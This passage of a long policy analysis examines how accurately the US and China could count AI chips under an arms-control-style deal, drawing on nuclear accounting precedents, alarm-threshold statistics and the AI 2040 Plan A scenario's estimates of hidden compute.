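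Buying every smuggled chip in China would be expensive but possible. At the $18,000 to $25,000 per H100e used earlier, Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e would cost $12 billion to $16.5 billion, and probably less as the chips age. A generous price would encourage people to smuggle in more chips to sell, but limiting the offer to chips sold before a certain date, as identified by serial number, would prevent most of that.

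Smugglers would also need protection from prosecution. Selling restricted chips is legal in China, so a Chinese owner risks little at home by declaring them, but the serial numbers could expose suppliers in Singapore, Malaysia or the United States. The amnesty would have to come mainly from those countries' governments, and their prosecutors would have to give up some cases in exchange for a better count. A deadline would help, because owners have little reason to come forward if they can do so at any time.

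Baker and colleagues propose anonymous reporting and payments for whistleblowers, along with regular meetings between inspectors and staff, so that an employer cannot easily tell who spoke. At the same prices, a site with 10,000 H100e would hold $180 million to $250 million worth of hardware, so a reward of only 1% of that value would still be about $2 million. Large rewards would also attract false reports, which inspectors would have to spend time checking.

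Payments will not persuade a government that has decided to cheat. Scher and colleagues rate compensation as very useful for finding small clusters at home but only somewhat useful for international checks. The main benefit to a rival is that chips that remain missing are harder to explain as private stock once private owners have had a safe and profitable way to come forward.

### What happened with nuclear material

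Governments have tried to account for old stocks of nuclear material in a similar way, and the results show roughly how accurate such a count can be.

In 1991 South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), inspectors checked the list by calculating a balance for uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs. The amount entering an enrichment plant should equal the amount in the enriched product plus the amount in the leftover depleted uranium.

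The balances for both enrichment plants showed an "apparent discrepancy", probably because the depleted uranium was worth so little that managers had not measured it carefully. Inspectors therefore also studied operating records, including the first plant's electricity use since 1980. Many records went back to the mid-1970s, although states had to keep them for only five years. South Africa refused to identify some of its foreign suppliers and withheld the shipping documents, and China might do the same with smuggled chips.

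The inspectors found no evidence that the list was incomplete. In 1993, after examining many thousands of records from the first plant, the IAEA concluded that the plant's balance was consistent with the uranium that had gone in. The Belfer Center at Harvard notes that in September of that year the agency was still checking whether the account of low-enriched uranium production was complete. By then the inspectors had been working for two years, with a cooperative government and two enrichment plants to check.

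The case also shows how much an inspection can miss. During the 1992 check, inspectors visited a military site in the Kalahari Desert and found no evidence of nuclear testing. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk revealed that South Africa had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before joining the treaty. It had also drilled test shafts at the Kalahari site in the 1970s, though it never used them. The disclosure did not invalidate the uranium count, because South Africa had melted down the bomb material and included it in the declaration.

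*The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944–2009* (U.S. Department of Energy, 2012) compares the government's records with its measured stock. The United States had made or acquired 111.7 tonnes of plutonium and recorded the removal of 14.0 tonnes, mostly as waste. After a small adjustment for classified transactions and rounding, it should have had 97.8 tonnes, but it had 95.4 tonnes, a difference of 2.4 tonnes.

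The gap of 2.4 tonnes is about 2% of all the plutonium acquired. At 8 kg per bomb, the IAEA's planning figure, it would be enough for 300 bombs. The department thinks most of it went into waste that staff recorded inaccurately, especially before 1970. The gap was 2.8 tonnes in 1994 and shrank when workers recovered 0.4 tonnes while clearing out old facilities.

The amount of plutonium in the waste is also uncertain. The department estimated 9.7 tonnes, while the Institute for Policy Studies' *Plutonium Wastes from the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Complex* put the total at about 12.7 tonnes. If the higher figure is right, the additional 3 tonnes more than explain the gap, and some of the production records must be wrong too.

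**Russian uranium.** Outsiders know much less about Russia's highly enriched uranium. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Russian Federation* gives the stock as 680 tonnes, the same figure that the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts, published in 2017. That is more than half of the 1,240 tonnes that IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) gives for the whole world. The panel has put the uncertainty in its Russian estimate at about 120 tonnes either way, or 18%. By the IAEA's planning figures, 120 tonnes is enough for more than 4,000 bombs. The uncertainty remains even though the Soviet Union stopped making this material for weapons in the late 1980s.

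The United States was off by about 2% when it counted its own plutonium from its own records, while experts estimating a rival's stock of nuclear material from outside allow for an error of nearly 20%. The corresponding uncertainty for China's chips is 35%. Access to records and sites could probably reduce that uncertainty a great deal, but an error much below 2% would be smaller than the United States achieved for its own plutonium.

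### Where chips differ from uranium

Chips are easier to count than uranium in one respect. They are separate objects with serial numbers, so a careful count can be exact. Inspectors have to weigh and analyse uranium, and small measurement errors add up over the years.

Chips are much harder to trace once someone has moved them. Enriched uranium leaves particles that inspectors can collect and analyse for their isotopes, and the IAEA took such samples in South Africa, but chips leave no comparable trace. An empty room with good cooling and a large power supply may suggest that computers were there, but not which ones or how many.

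Chips also wear out within years and lose value quickly as faster ones appear, while uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years. Unlike hidden uranium, a hidden stock of chips is therefore a temporary problem, even if the state runs the chips until they fail.

But a short working life also gives a state an excuse for missing chips, since some really will have been scrapped. In both South Africa and the United States, the largest uncertainties came from material that managers considered nearly worthless and recorded badly. Old chips will probably cause the same problem. Companies could prevent some of it now, at little cost, by recording the serial number of each chip they scrap and keeping proof of its destruction.

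## From a percentage to a number of chips, and what they could do

An error of 2% sounds small, but its importance depends on the size of the stock and on what the missing chips could do. Before converting a percentage into chips, a negotiator needs to know four things about it:

- what it is a percentage of, such as the world's stock, one country's stock or only the chips that country has declared
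- the date of that stock
- the confidence level, since a 90% range is wider than an 80% range
- which end of the range matters for the decision

The conversion itself is one multiplication:

number of chips in H100e = percentage × stock on that date

### Equal percentages, unequal numbers

The table uses the central estimates of chips by location, with the US stock taken as 72% of the world's.

| Stock | Date | H100e | 1% | 5% |
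|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | end of 2025 | 20.2 million | 202,000 | 1.0 million |
| United States | end of 2025 | 14.5 million | 145,000 | 725,000 |
| China | end of 2025 | 1.9 million | 19,000 | 95,000 |
| World | mid-2026 | about 30 million | 300,000 | 1.5 million |
| United States | mid-2026 | about 22 million | 220,000 | 1.1 million |
| China | mid-2026 | about 3 million | 30,000 | 150,000 |

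At the end of 2025, a 5% error would have been 725,000 H100e for the United States and 95,000 for China. The US error would equal 38% of China's entire stock. China would need an estimate accurate to about 0.65% to know the US stock to within 95,000 H100e. An agreement that allowed both sides the same percentage error would therefore leave China much less certain about the number of American chips than the United States was about the number of Chinese ones.

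A percentage of the declared stock can be even more misleading, because it leaves out any undeclared chips. For example, a 1% error in a declared stock of 1.5 million H100e is only 15,000 H100e, but that figure doesn't include any chips that were never declared.

The number of extra chips to allow for also depends on the confidence level. The simulation for China at the end of 2025 had a median of 1.9 million H100e, with a 10% chance that the true stock was above about 2.5 million and a 1% chance that it was above about 3.5 million. Someone accepting a 10% risk of underestimating the stock would allow for about 600,000 H100e above the median, while someone accepting only a 1% risk would allow for about 1.6 million extra.

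The range is lopsided, so its average width of 35% is inaccurate for both ends. A government worried about hidden chips should use the upper end. A government that wants to know whether a proposed limit would force its rival to give anything up should use the lower end, because a limit of 1.6 million would not require China to give up any chips if it had only 1.45 million.

### From chips to training runs

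The number of calculations a stock could do in a given time is:

operations = H100e × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision. Utilisation is the share of that peak that a training run achieves, and 40% is a reasonable assumption. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds.

Suppose a search misses 1.5% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, or about 303,000 H100e. In a year those chips could do:

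303,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 3.8 × 10^27 operations

The largest training run with a published compute estimate as of September 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 operations, so the missing chips could do almost eight times as much in a year. Companies have probably done larger runs since, which would make the ratio smaller.

| H100e | Example | Operations a year | Days to match a run of 5 × 10^26 |
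|---|---|---|---|
| 95,000 | 5% of China's stock | 1.2 × 10^27 | 152 |
| 303,000 | 1.5% of the world's stock | 3.8 × 10^27 | 48 |
| 660,000 | Epoch AI's median for smuggled chips | 8.3 × 10^27 | 22 |
| 725,000 | 5% of the US stock | 9.2 × 10^27 | 20 |

These figures assume that every missing chip exists, works and spends all its time on one training run. Some of the missing chips may be bookkeeping errors, and a real project would also need chips for experiments and failed runs.

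Number format could push the figures the other way, because a developer who trained entirely at 8-bit precision could do up to twice as many operations. The training times in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues imply about 10^15 useful operations per second per chip, two and a half times the rate used here. Two analysts could therefore agree on the number of hidden chips and still disagree considerably about how long those chips would take to train a given model.

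### What scattered chips lose

At 1.22 kW each, 303,000 H100s would need about 370 MW of IT power. To stay below the satellite detection limit of about 10 MW per site, a state would have to spread the chips across at least 37 sites, with about 8,200 chips at each.

Training one model across many sites is harder than training it in one building because the chips ordinarily combine their results after every step, and links between cities are much slower than those inside a data centre. A method called DiLoCo reduces the traffic by letting each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. Google DeepMind's newer version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the changes in pieces, compresses them to 4-bit numbers, and continues training during the transfer.

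Clark (2025) reports in *Import AI 398* that DeepMind tested the method on models of 35 million to 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It worked roughly as well as ordinary training with about a hundredth of the bandwidth. Clark also mentions INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that the company Prime Intellect trained with an open version of DiLoCo. These models are tiny compared with those of the leading laboratories, so the tests do not show how much a run on 37 sites would lose.

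Bandwidth may be a smaller obstacle than whether a very large model still learns well when its copies at different sites train separately for an hour at a time. The changes to a model with a trillion parameters, at 4 bits each, come to 4 trillion bits. A connection of 10 gigabits per second could send them in about seven minutes, which is fast enough if the sites combine their changes every hour.

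Even if scattering the chips halved their utilisation to 20%, the 303,000 H100e could do 1.9 × 10^27 operations a year, nearly four times the published record. Scattering also matters less once a model has been trained, because each site can run its own copies without exchanging anything with the others.

The loss is much greater for a state that builds a hidden stock from ordinary consumer hardware. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that hundreds of small chips are a poor substitute for one H100, even when their combined speed matches it, because of delays between them and limited memory. If so, an inventory that leaves out laptops and gaming PCs misses less useful compute than their total speed suggests.

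### How much a state could hide from a deal

The AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has made the most detailed public attempt to estimate how much compute a state could hide. Its *AI 2040*, released in July 2026, recommends a path called Plan A, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarises the aim as delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until 2040. The project's figures for hidden compute are judgements from a model built for this scenario, and nobody has tested them in an actual search.

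*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes how the two governments count chips in its scenario. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100e declare them first. Within a year, the count covers every company with more than 0.001% of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100e. About 1% of sales remain untraced, mostly because smugglers kept no records of their customers or owners had scrapped the chips. Investigators later find half of the untraced chips in data centres identified from satellite images. The governments offer payments and amnesties for the remaining 0.5%.

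A supplement on covert projects covers the same problem from the side of a state that plans to cheat. It assumes that China competently diverts chips starting a year before the deal, and that the United States competently carries out its own side of the plan. The project's 80% range is that China then obtains between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation, with a 10% chance of more than 1.4%. When the project released the scenario, the median was 1.5 million H100e, before allowing for the chance that someone finds the chips later.

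That median is almost 80% of all the compute in China at the end of 2025, but only 1% of the world's compute at the later date the estimate refers to. If 2,800 H100e is 0.001% of the world's compute, the total is 280 million H100e. In a reply to readers, the AI Futures Project gives about 200 million for the start of 2029. The table converts the main figures using both totals.

| Figure in or about the scenario | Share of world compute | H100e |
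|---|---|---|
| Diverted without clear evidence, 80% range | 0.1% to 1.4% | 200,000–280,000 to 2.8–3.9 million |
| Median diverted | 0.5% to 0.75% | 1.5 million |
| Untraced after the satellite search | 0.5% | 1.0 to 1.4 million |
| Covert project in one branch of the story | about 0.2% | 500,000 |

These figures are compatible, because the median is close to what remains untraced after the satellite search, and the project in the story is fairly small but still within the range.

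A more widely quoted figure comes from Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), according to which the two governments could find all but 1.5% of existing chips. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, wrote parts of the scenario, but Hamamoto points out that the figure comes from Alexander's post and that the scenario's main text uses "no more than about 1%". The origin of the 1.5% is unclear, but it may be the top of the project's range, rounded up.

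Alexander applies the 1.5% to China's own chips, while the project's range is a share of the world's. If China still had about a tenth of the world's compute in 2029, 1.5% of its chips would be 300,000 to 420,000 H100e, and 1.5% of the world's compute would be 3.0 to 4.2 million. Quoting "98.5% found" without the base therefore leaves the number of missing chips uncertain by a factor of ten.

### Is the estimate too low?

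Current smuggling gives some reason to think so. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e was 3.3% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, and even the low end of its range, 290,000, was 1.4%. So smugglers had probably already moved a larger share of the world's compute into China than the AI Futures Project expects a determined government to hide in 2029.

The two estimates can both be right because the world's stock is growing fast. By 2029 the same 660,000 H100e would be only 0.2% to 0.3% of the total, and many of the chips would have failed. China might also declare its smuggled chips. But if smugglers kept taking 3% of the world's compute, they would have moved 6 to 8 million H100e by 2029, at least four times the project's median. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the United States enforces its controls competently in the years before the deal.

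It also relies on most chips being in places that inspectors can easily check. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's executive director, say that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that states could declare. That is plausible for a state that declares honestly, but no public search has come close to confirming it. Epoch AI's catalogue of large sites covers only about 45%.

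Cost would probably not prevent a state from hiding this much. By Hamamoto's figures, 2,800 H100e cost about $18 million in the scenario, or $6,400 each. At that price, 1.5 million would cost a little under $10 billion.

### Why hidden chips might need more than a decade

Astral Codex Ten reports that a project with the missing chips would need "north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage. That may seem surprisingly long, since the missing 1.5 million H100e could do about 1.9 × 10^28 operations a year. A reader commenting under *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* recalls that the fictional company in *AI 2027* used 4 × 10^28 operations to create its superintelligent model, which the missing chips could do in about two years.

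But a covert project would first have to work out how to build such a model. That takes many experiments and, increasingly, AI systems that do the research, all running on the same hidden chips. A reply under the same article, apparently from one of the scenario's authors, says that a covert project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal. It also could not easily use the much larger number of legal AI systems for its research, because monitors would be checking what those systems did.

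Another reader asked why a covert project would take ten years to do what looked like one year's work, since the scenario's unrestricted race reaches superintelligence about a year after the point at which the deal takes effect. A simple calculation shows how it could. With a thirtieth of the compute and no better algorithms, one year of a leading laboratory's work takes 30 years. If algorithms become g times as efficient each year, the time T in years is the solution of:

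(g^T − 1) ÷ ln g = 30

The left side adds up the work done over T years, with each chip doing more as its algorithms improve. One commenter on the scenario thinks most chips fail after about five years of use and doubts that a hidden project could easily replace them. The last column assumes that half the chips fail every five years.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Years needed if no chips fail | Years needed if half fail every five years |
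|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | never |
| 1.2-fold | 10 | 19 |
| 1.5-fold | 6 | 8 |
| 2-fold | 4 | 5 |
| 3-fold | 3 | 4 |

The AI Futures Project's own model is more detailed, but in the table the covert project takes more than a decade only if the algorithms available to it improve by less than about 1.2-fold a year, or 1.4-fold if chips fail at this rate. Halving the number of chips would add only about two years if algorithms improved 1.5-fold a year and no chips failed.

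Members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects while they were writing, and they remain substantially uncertain. Their current best guess is a 10% chance that a covert project would reach AI better than top human experts before 2040 without anyone detecting it. They put the chance that the deal itself would collapse or become seriously weaker by then at about 50%. They also think someone would very likely detect a project with 500,000 H100e, though they are less sure of this for the years before lie detectors and other new verification technology arrive in the scenario.

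### If better algorithms reduce the compute needed

The most serious objection is that better algorithms could make a small hidden stock much more dangerous, and counting chips would not reveal the change. Some critics of the plan expect researchers to discover a fundamentally more efficient way for AI to learn, which could produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The plan requires companies to publish nearly all their research, which might even help a covert project use such a discovery.

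The AI Futures Project accepts that ideas will leak and tries to limit the effect. In its scenario, regulators slow work on algorithms and let AI improve mainly through larger training runs, which a project with few chips cannot copy. The AI Futures Project also thinks sudden breakthroughs that work with far less compute are rare. For example, researchers have long thought about brain-like designs but haven't succeeded yet. This record is fair evidence about the past, but weaker evidence about a period when AI systems would do much of the research.

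It is also uncertain how much regulators could slow the work. One commenter imagines an Indian company publishing a training method with too little detail, an understaffed American agency taking months to notice its effects, and everyone else copying it in the meantime. He thinks this kind of regulation could at most halve the pace of progress. If algorithmic efficiency would otherwise triple each year, it would then still grow about 1.7-fold a year, and by the calculation above, the covert project would need only five or six years. Romeo Dean, who led the project's research on verification, has reportedly agreed that regulation would have to do most of the slowing, because publishing research would not discourage the work enough.

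Chips also improve. Alexander warns that AI that needs a city-sized data centre today may eventually need only the hardware of a university laboratory, and neither side could then be sure the other had nothing hidden. In that case, even finding 99.9% of the world's compute would not be enough.

The danger from hidden chips also depends on how much compute everyone else has. World compute in the scenario reaches 60 billion H100e in 2034, so a hidden 1.5 million would be only 0.0025% of it. The AI Futures Project therefore thinks a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little advantage under Plan A, but might gain a real one if the world had shut down AI development and dismantled its chip factories. The researcher Tom Davidson sees a different risk in allowing so much growth, because a country that left the deal could quickly turn its declared chips to the research the deal had restricted.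 Those chips would far outnumber any that inspectors had missed.

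## Writing a deal that tolerates the remaining error

Any deal would have to work even if each side had chips that the other could not find. Negotiators would need to choose what to limit, work out how much hidden compute that limit can tolerate, leave a safety margin, and agree on what happens when a count does not balance. The choice of limit comes first, because 100,000 hidden chips would barely affect some limits but defeat others.

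### What to limit

A cap on a country's total stock is the simplest limit, and it tolerates hidden chips fairly well. A country that hid 200,000 H100e on top of a cap of 2 million would have 10% more compute than it agreed to. Even if it could add all the hidden chips to its largest training run, the run would finish only about 9% sooner. But a cap does not restrict what the country does with its legal chips.

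A deal that fixed the ratio between the American and Chinese stocks would let both grow. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleship tonnage for the United States, Britain and Japan this way, in the ratio 5:5:3. A small percentage error in either stock would change the ratio only slightly. But the same percentage error would be many more chips for the United States than for China, so China would want the deal to state the permitted error in chips, while the United States would probably prefer a percentage.

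A third option is to limit how many chips may work together outside monitored buildings. This does not need a complete national count, because scattered chips are legal, but a single hidden cluster above the limit would violate it. The obvious way to evade the limit is to train across several sites, so the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues treats chips in different places as one cluster if fast links connect them or they work on the same job.

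Finally, a deal could limit use, for example by banning training runs above a certain size. Inspectors would then have to check what the declared chips are doing, which no count can show. The count still matters for hidden chips, since their owner could run anything on them. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, the number that could break the ban within a year is:

hidden H100e = limit in operations ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7)

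| Largest permitted training run, operations | Hidden H100e that could reach it in a year |
|---|---|
| 10^24 | 80 |
| 10^26 | 8,000 |
| 5 × 10^26 (largest published by September 2025) | 40,000 |
| 10^27 | 79,000 |
| 10^28 | 790,000 |

A count that might miss 200,000 H100e could support a ban on runs of 10^28 operations, but not one on runs of 10^26.

Past negotiators often chose limits they could check. Scher and colleagues note that the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground tests because they were hard to detect. The first US–Soviet agreement on long-range missiles, in 1972, limited launchers instead of missiles because satellites could count silos, while a spare missile could be stored in any large warehouse. By the same reasoning, current methods of counting chips suit a cap on total stock better than a low limit on training.

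### How much cheating matters

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) considers a monitoring system that works perfectly but covers only 80% of a state's AI hardware. It says that whether a rival should worry about the other 20% depends on why the two sides wanted the agreement. It also points out that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable. Negotiators can become more certain about hardware by adding checks, which take money and time and reduce secrecy, but it is harder to do this for rules about people's behavior.

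American officials judged verification of treaties with the Soviet Union adequate if it could detect militarily significant cheating in time to respond and deny the other side any benefit, a test that Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, described in 1988. What counts as significant depends on how much each side already has. When both sides had thousands of warheads, a few hidden missiles would have changed little.

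The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a whole class of missiles, shows how a deal can tolerate uncertainty about stocks. American agencies disagreed about how many spare SS-20 missiles the Soviet Union had made, so they could not rule out a hidden stock. The treaty's supporters argued that hidden missiles would lose much of their military value because crews could never openly test or practise with them. Because the ban was total, finding even one missile after the deadline would also prove a violation. Harack and colleagues say the treaty achieved rather high certainty through years of detailed negotiation and a focus on one narrow kind of activity.

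The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 dealt with measurement error more directly. It limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but seismologists could estimate a test's size only to within about a factor of two. The two governments therefore agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. The US government still accused the Soviet Union of likely violations in the 1980s, though many seismologists thought the data were consistent with compliance. In 1988 each side measured a test at the other's site. A 1990 protocol added on-site measurements to the treaty, and both countries then ratified it.

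The IAEA instead uses fixed quantities that are the same for every country. Its 1972 model agreement, INFCIRC/153, aims for the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material. A significant quantity is roughly what a first bomb might require, such as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The traditional detection goals are one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for spent fuel and one year for low-enriched uranium. These goals roughly follow the time a state would need to turn each material into a weapon.

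The same two numbers, significant quantity and timeliness, can be calculated for chips. If the deal banned training runs of 5 × 10^26 operations, the significant quantity would be about 40,000 H100e, enough to finish such a run in a year. A hidden stock of 220,000 H100e could finish it in 66 days, so a yearly count could come ten months too late.

The right standard depends on what the deal is meant to prevent. If each side mainly fears that the other will get ahead, hidden chips matter in proportion to the legal ones, as hidden missiles did in arms control. If the fear is that anyone will build a dangerous system, the deal needs a fixed limit on hidden chips, however much legal compute exists.

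### Near-complete control or a small hidden share

Scher and colleagues take the fixed-quantity view, arguing that the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. Their draft's threshold of 16 H100e per cluster follows from this view. That much hardware cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would own it. The draft also requires approval for training runs above 10^22 operations, which they estimate 16 H100e could reach in about a week.

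They admit that clusters below 100 H100e may be quite difficult to find, and they chose a limit of 16 partly because a lower one would be even harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion by dividing enforcement into three tasks: keeping declared chips within the rules, bringing new chips under control, and finding hidden chips. As the amount of compute needed for a violation falls, finding hidden chips is the first task to become impossible.

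Better algorithms would make this worse. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep up, a limit of 16 H100e would have to drop to about 5 after one year and below 2 after two. The draft therefore also bans research into better algorithms, but inspectors would find that ban much harder to check than a count of chips.

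A limit of 16 probably could not give either government confidence that its rival was hiding nothing. It could still be useful as a legal rule, as the INF Treaty's total ban was. Any undeclared rack of chips would be a violation, without anyone having to show that it was large enough to matter.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A tolerates a hidden share of around 1% of the world's compute, which is closer to the arms-control standard and more realistic for inspectors to meet. But if a breakthrough let a small stock of chips produce dangerous AI, only the fixed-quantity view would still make sense, and neither plan could guarantee that inspectors would find them.

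### When to raise an alarm

Whatever the standard, someone has to decide how large a discrepancy calls for action. Suppose the records show that a state should have 2 million H100e, and inspectors compare this with their count. Even if no chips are missing, errors in the records and the count will produce some gap. Assume these errors follow a bell curve with a standard error of 3%, or 60,000 H100e.

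If the inspectors raise an alarm whenever the gap exceeds 120,000, they will do so falsely about 2% of the time. But if 120,000 chips really are missing, the measured gap is as likely to fall below that number as above it, so they will miss the violation half the time. To catch a real gap 95% of the time, it has to be larger than the alarm level by 1.645 standard errors:

gap caught 95% of the time = 120,000 + 1.645 × 60,000 ≈ 219,000

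| Alarm level, H100e | False alarms per count | Chance of catching 120,000 missing | Gap caught 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 16% | 84% | 159,000 |
| 99,000 | 5% | 64% | 198,000 |
| 120,000 | 2% | 50% | 219,000 |
| 180,000 | 0.1% | 16% | 279,000 |

Moving the alarm level only exchanges one kind of mistake for the other. Reducing both requires a better count.

The IAEA does the same calculation for nuclear plants. It calls the gap "material unaccounted for", which is the opening stock plus everything that arrived, minus everything that left and the closing stock. The agency usually assumes a 5% false alarm rate and a 95% chance of detection, as in the second row, so a loss has to be about 3.3 standard errors to be detected. For a plant that separates 7 tonnes of plutonium a year, with the 1% error the agency expects, that is about 230 kg, or almost 29 significant quantities.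 The agency therefore adds cameras, seals and more frequent balances at such plants. A chip deal would need similar additional measures, because a very large cluster could stay hidden even with a 3% error.

An error of 3% is also much better than anyone could achieve now. The current range for China implies a standard error of roughly 21%. If the alarm is again set at two standard errors, about 1.5 million of China's 2 million H100e would have to be missing before inspectors had a 95% chance of noticing. Even with a 3% standard error for the American stock at the end of 2025, Chinese inspectors could reliably detect only gaps of at least 1.6 million H100e, which is more than 80% of China's total compute.

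The chance of at least one false alarm also grows with repeated counts. With a 2.3% chance each time, ten independent yearly counts would give a 21% chance of at least one false alarm, or 37% if both countries were counted. In practice the counts would not be independent, because an old bookkeeping mistake would appear every year until someone corrected it. Inspectors should therefore not treat a second alarm of the same size as new evidence.

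A patient cheater could try to stay below the alarm level by removing 40,000 H100e a year for five years. If inspectors drew up a separate balance for each year, with an error of 60,000 each time, they would have only a 38% chance of raising an alarm over the five years. If they kept a running total and its error stayed at 60,000, the missing chips would add up to 200,000 H100e by the fifth year, and the chance of an alarm that year would be 91%. James Baker, then US secretary of state, said in 1992 that nuclear arms verification should also reveal patterns of small violations.

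### How large a safety margin

The alarm calculation shows how far below a dangerous level the cap has to be. Some chips may escape notice, and the other side needs time to respond once it does notice a violation:

cap = dangerous stock − gap that might go unnoticed − chips added before others can respond

Suppose American negotiators decided that 2.5 million H100e in China would be dangerous. They might fail to detect an excess of 220,000 over the cap. If they then needed three months to confirm a violation and respond, Huawei could add another 220,000 at its expected 2026 rate of 880,000 a year. The cap should therefore be about 2.06 million, to leave room for both amounts. This assumes that someone can name a dangerous level, and that level is much less certain than any number in the count.

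China would presumably object to a cap lowered only to allow for American uncertainty. The deal could tie the cap to the precision of the count. If better access for inspectors halved the standard error to 30,000, the gap that might go unnoticed would fall to about 110,000, and the cap could rise by as much as the gap had fallen. Each state would then benefit from giving inspectors more access. The two sides would have to agree on the formula before the first inspection, because afterwards each would know which formula favored it.

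A state would also want to stay somewhat below its own cap, because chips in transit or waiting for repair can easily cause a small, unintended breach. A clause like the one in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty could excuse such breaches, as long as it also limited their size and set a deadline for correcting them.

### When the count does not balance

If cheating is rare enough, an alarm is more likely to be false than true. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a state has hidden 219,000 H100e and a 90% chance that it has hidden none. An alarm at 120,000 H100e raises the probability of cheating to 82%. If the initial chance was 1%, the same alarm raises it to only 30%. The deal should therefore treat an alarm as the start of an inquiry.

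Such inquiries can take a long time even in a friendly country. In January 2003 Japan reported that its Tokai reprocessing plant was missing 206 kg of plutonium after about 25 years of operation, or 3% of all the plutonium the plant had separated. A few months later Japan reduced the figure to 59 kg, mainly because more plutonium had gone into waste than the earlier records showed.

Scher and colleagues propose much shorter deadlines. A state would have to acknowledge another state's concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. They took the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days, and halved the limit because AI develops so quickly. Five days may be enough to find a missing shipment, but it is hardly enough to go through years of scrapping records.

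If the explanation failed, the other state could request a challenge inspection, with access to the site within 24 hours. A serious weakness of the draft is that each state could block inspections of its own sites, because the council that approves them would at first consist of the United States and China and would act only by consensus. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote against it within 12 hours. Even so, no state requested one in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because a request is a public accusation.

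The draft also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country. That might be enough to follow up good tips. But at that rate, the 299 random visits needed to detect hidden chips at 1% of sites would take 15 years, so those visits would need a separate quota.

A deal should also state who has to prove what. Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's board can report a state to the UN Security Council if inspectors are unable to verify that no nuclear material was diverted, even without proof of diversion. This prevents a state from winning a dispute simply by refusing access, but the state can still leave the agreement. When the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two North Korean sites in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

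In 1983, American satellites spotted a Soviet radar station near Krasnoyarsk. The Soviet government claimed it was for tracking objects in space and admitted only in 1989 that it violated the treaty on missile defences. The six-year dispute did little military harm because the station never went into operation, whereas hidden chips could be working throughout a dispute.

The deal therefore needs a rule that applies while the dispute over missing chips continues. Scher and colleagues already count broken chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction, and negotiators could treat missing chips the same way. If 150,000 H100e were missing, the state would have to switch off enough declared chips to stay under its cap with the missing ones included. This would protect the other side whether the missing chips were hidden or scrapped, and nobody would have to prove guilt first. However,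 an honest state with poor records would have to leave $2.7 billion to $3.75 billion worth of hardware idle, at the prices used earlier.

Scher and colleagues also list extra monitoring, the surrender of hardware, sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes. Plan A relies instead on each side placing data centres where the other could destroy them, so a state that broke the deal would risk losing its compute. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, objects that it contains no procedure for settling disagreements before either side resorts to destroying data centres. The critique adds that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar clearly shows when missiles are in the air, while evidence of dangerous AI work would consist of experts disagreeing with one another.

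In a reply, someone who appears to be one of the plan's authors says the team debated how much structure to impose and would accept a better proposal. He argues that openness and mutual vulnerability would still improve on the present, even if governments handled each dispute as it arose. That may be true for a large and obvious violation, but a gap in a chip count would usually be ambiguous, and the threat to destroy data centres would then be either unbelievable or dangerous. Friedman warns in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that such a threat could even encourage a state to strike first during a false alarm.

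### Hiding chips before signing

The prospect of a deal gives states a reason to hide chips before it starts, when moving them breaks no agreement. At the smuggling rate Epoch AI estimated for 2025, another 480,000 H100e would enter China outside any registry during a year of negotiations. That is more than twice the gap the alarm at 120,000 would reliably catch. Scher and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with bringing in large data centres first and small ones later, because each stage gives states time to move chips out of reach.

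Negotiators could reduce the incentive to hide chips by asking states to declare the stock they held on a date before the talks began. A chip moved out of its data centre after that date would then leave a gap in the records. This would work much better if companies had to keep their sales, delivery and scrapping records from now on. It would not reveal chips that a state had hidden earlier or bought through false buyers.

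Some deals would reward a state for overstating its stock. If each side had to cut its stock by 20%, a state could declare 200,000 broken or imaginary chips and remove those from its count before giving up any working ones. Inspectors can catch overstatement fairly easily by asking to see the declared chips, but that check does not reveal chips a state has left out of its declaration.

### What a declaration gives away

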